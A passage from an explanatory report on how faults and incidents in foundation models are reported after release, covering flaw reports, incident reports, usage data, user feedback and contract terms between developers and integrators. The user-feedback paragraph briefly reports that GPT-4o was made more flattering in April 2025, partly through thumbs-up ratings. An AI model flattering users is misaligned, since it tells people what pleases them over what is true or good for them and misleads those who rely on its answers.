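In the Philadelphia case, the developer itself ran the model and had the logs. When a fault appears in someone else's product, the developer has to hear about it from others. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report by Pratt and Tanjaya for the non-profit Partnership on AI, found that developers collect some information after release but generally don't share it, even as totals.

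| Channel | What it contains | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw report | A weakness that others can reproduce, whether or not it has hurt anyone | Developers have settled procedures for software security, but less settled ones for other faults |
| Incident report | An event that caused harm or nearly did | Public databases depend on people choosing to report, and companies have little shared machinery |
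| Usage data | How many people use a model, where and for what | Developers publish little, and see least of what happens in other companies' products |
| User feedback | Ratings, comments and complaints | Developers seldom publish summaries or explain what they did in response |

Flaw reporting works best where it follows software security practice. Someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, the maker gets time to fix it, and the details are published afterwards. Some companies also pay for reports of particular kinds of flaw. It is less obvious how an employer should report a hiring tool that ranks Polish applications too low. There has been no security breach, a single example proves little, and the fault may lie in the integrator's software, the model or the employer's own cut-off.

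A useful report would state the model and its version, how the reporter accessed it, its instructions, the input and output, and how often the fault occurs. Companies upstream hold some of these facts. An employer that doesn't know which model its tool uses can report only to the integrator. Composer 2's users were in that position until Fynn's discovery. A programmer who had found a fault inherited from Kimi K2.5 would have reported it to Cursor, and Moonshot AI and the other companies using its model might never have heard about it. The programmer also wouldn't have known that a warning about Kimi K2.5 applied to Composer 2.

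It is similarly unclear who should send incident reports. Pratt and Tanjaya describe "finger-pointing", in which each organisation assumes another is responsible because no agreed standard assigns the job. The EU's reporting duties for employers will only partly solve this problem, because they do not extend to the model's developer.

Usage data can help developers decide what to test. Before the midterms, Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. On election day, the share concerning elections or voting passed 5%. Anthropic also found that people were much more likely to ask for help choosing in judicial races and ballot measures than in better-known contests.

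The company that makes a voting guide could use that finding to add tests on judicial races, but Anthropic published it a month after the election. The figures also cover only Claude.ai, not products that other companies had built on Claude, where Anthropic's banner would not have appeared.

Pratt and Tanjaya think that the companies running the applications are often best placed to collect usage data, and that developers are often best placed to combine and publish it. Privacy rules, contracts and competition make sharing the data harder. An employer can't simply forward rejected applicants' CVs to a model developer, and an integrator may not want its supplier to know which customers are growing fastest. For open-weight models, the developer may not know who has downloaded a copy, so it has to rely on surveys or volunteers.

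User feedback is easy to collect but hard to interpret. In April 2025, thumbs-up ratings probably helped make GPT-4o more flattering, and user feedback then helped OpenAI notice within two days that something was wrong. A rating records only whether someone liked an answer. To learn whether the answer was true or good for that person, a developer needs a comment, a follow-up or an expert's opinion. OpenAI had expert opinions from its testers before the launch but gave the ratings more weight.

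Developers also have a commercial reason not to look too closely for incidents. Pratt and Tanjaya list legal and market scrutiny among the obstacles to sharing information. Anthropic drew press coverage and a rebuke from the police after it searched its logs and reported what it found, whereas a company that never searched would have had nothing to disclose. Customers who compare developers by their published incidents therefore also need to know how each developer looks for incidents, how often, and whom it tells.

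Pratt and Tanjaya recommend that companies publish totals for incidents, policy violations, usage and feedback, and use their contracts to set terms for sharing more detailed data. The maker of the hiring tool could start with one clause that lets it send the developer anonymised examples of a fault, and another that requires the developer to respond by a fixed date and to warn other customers if it confirms the problem.
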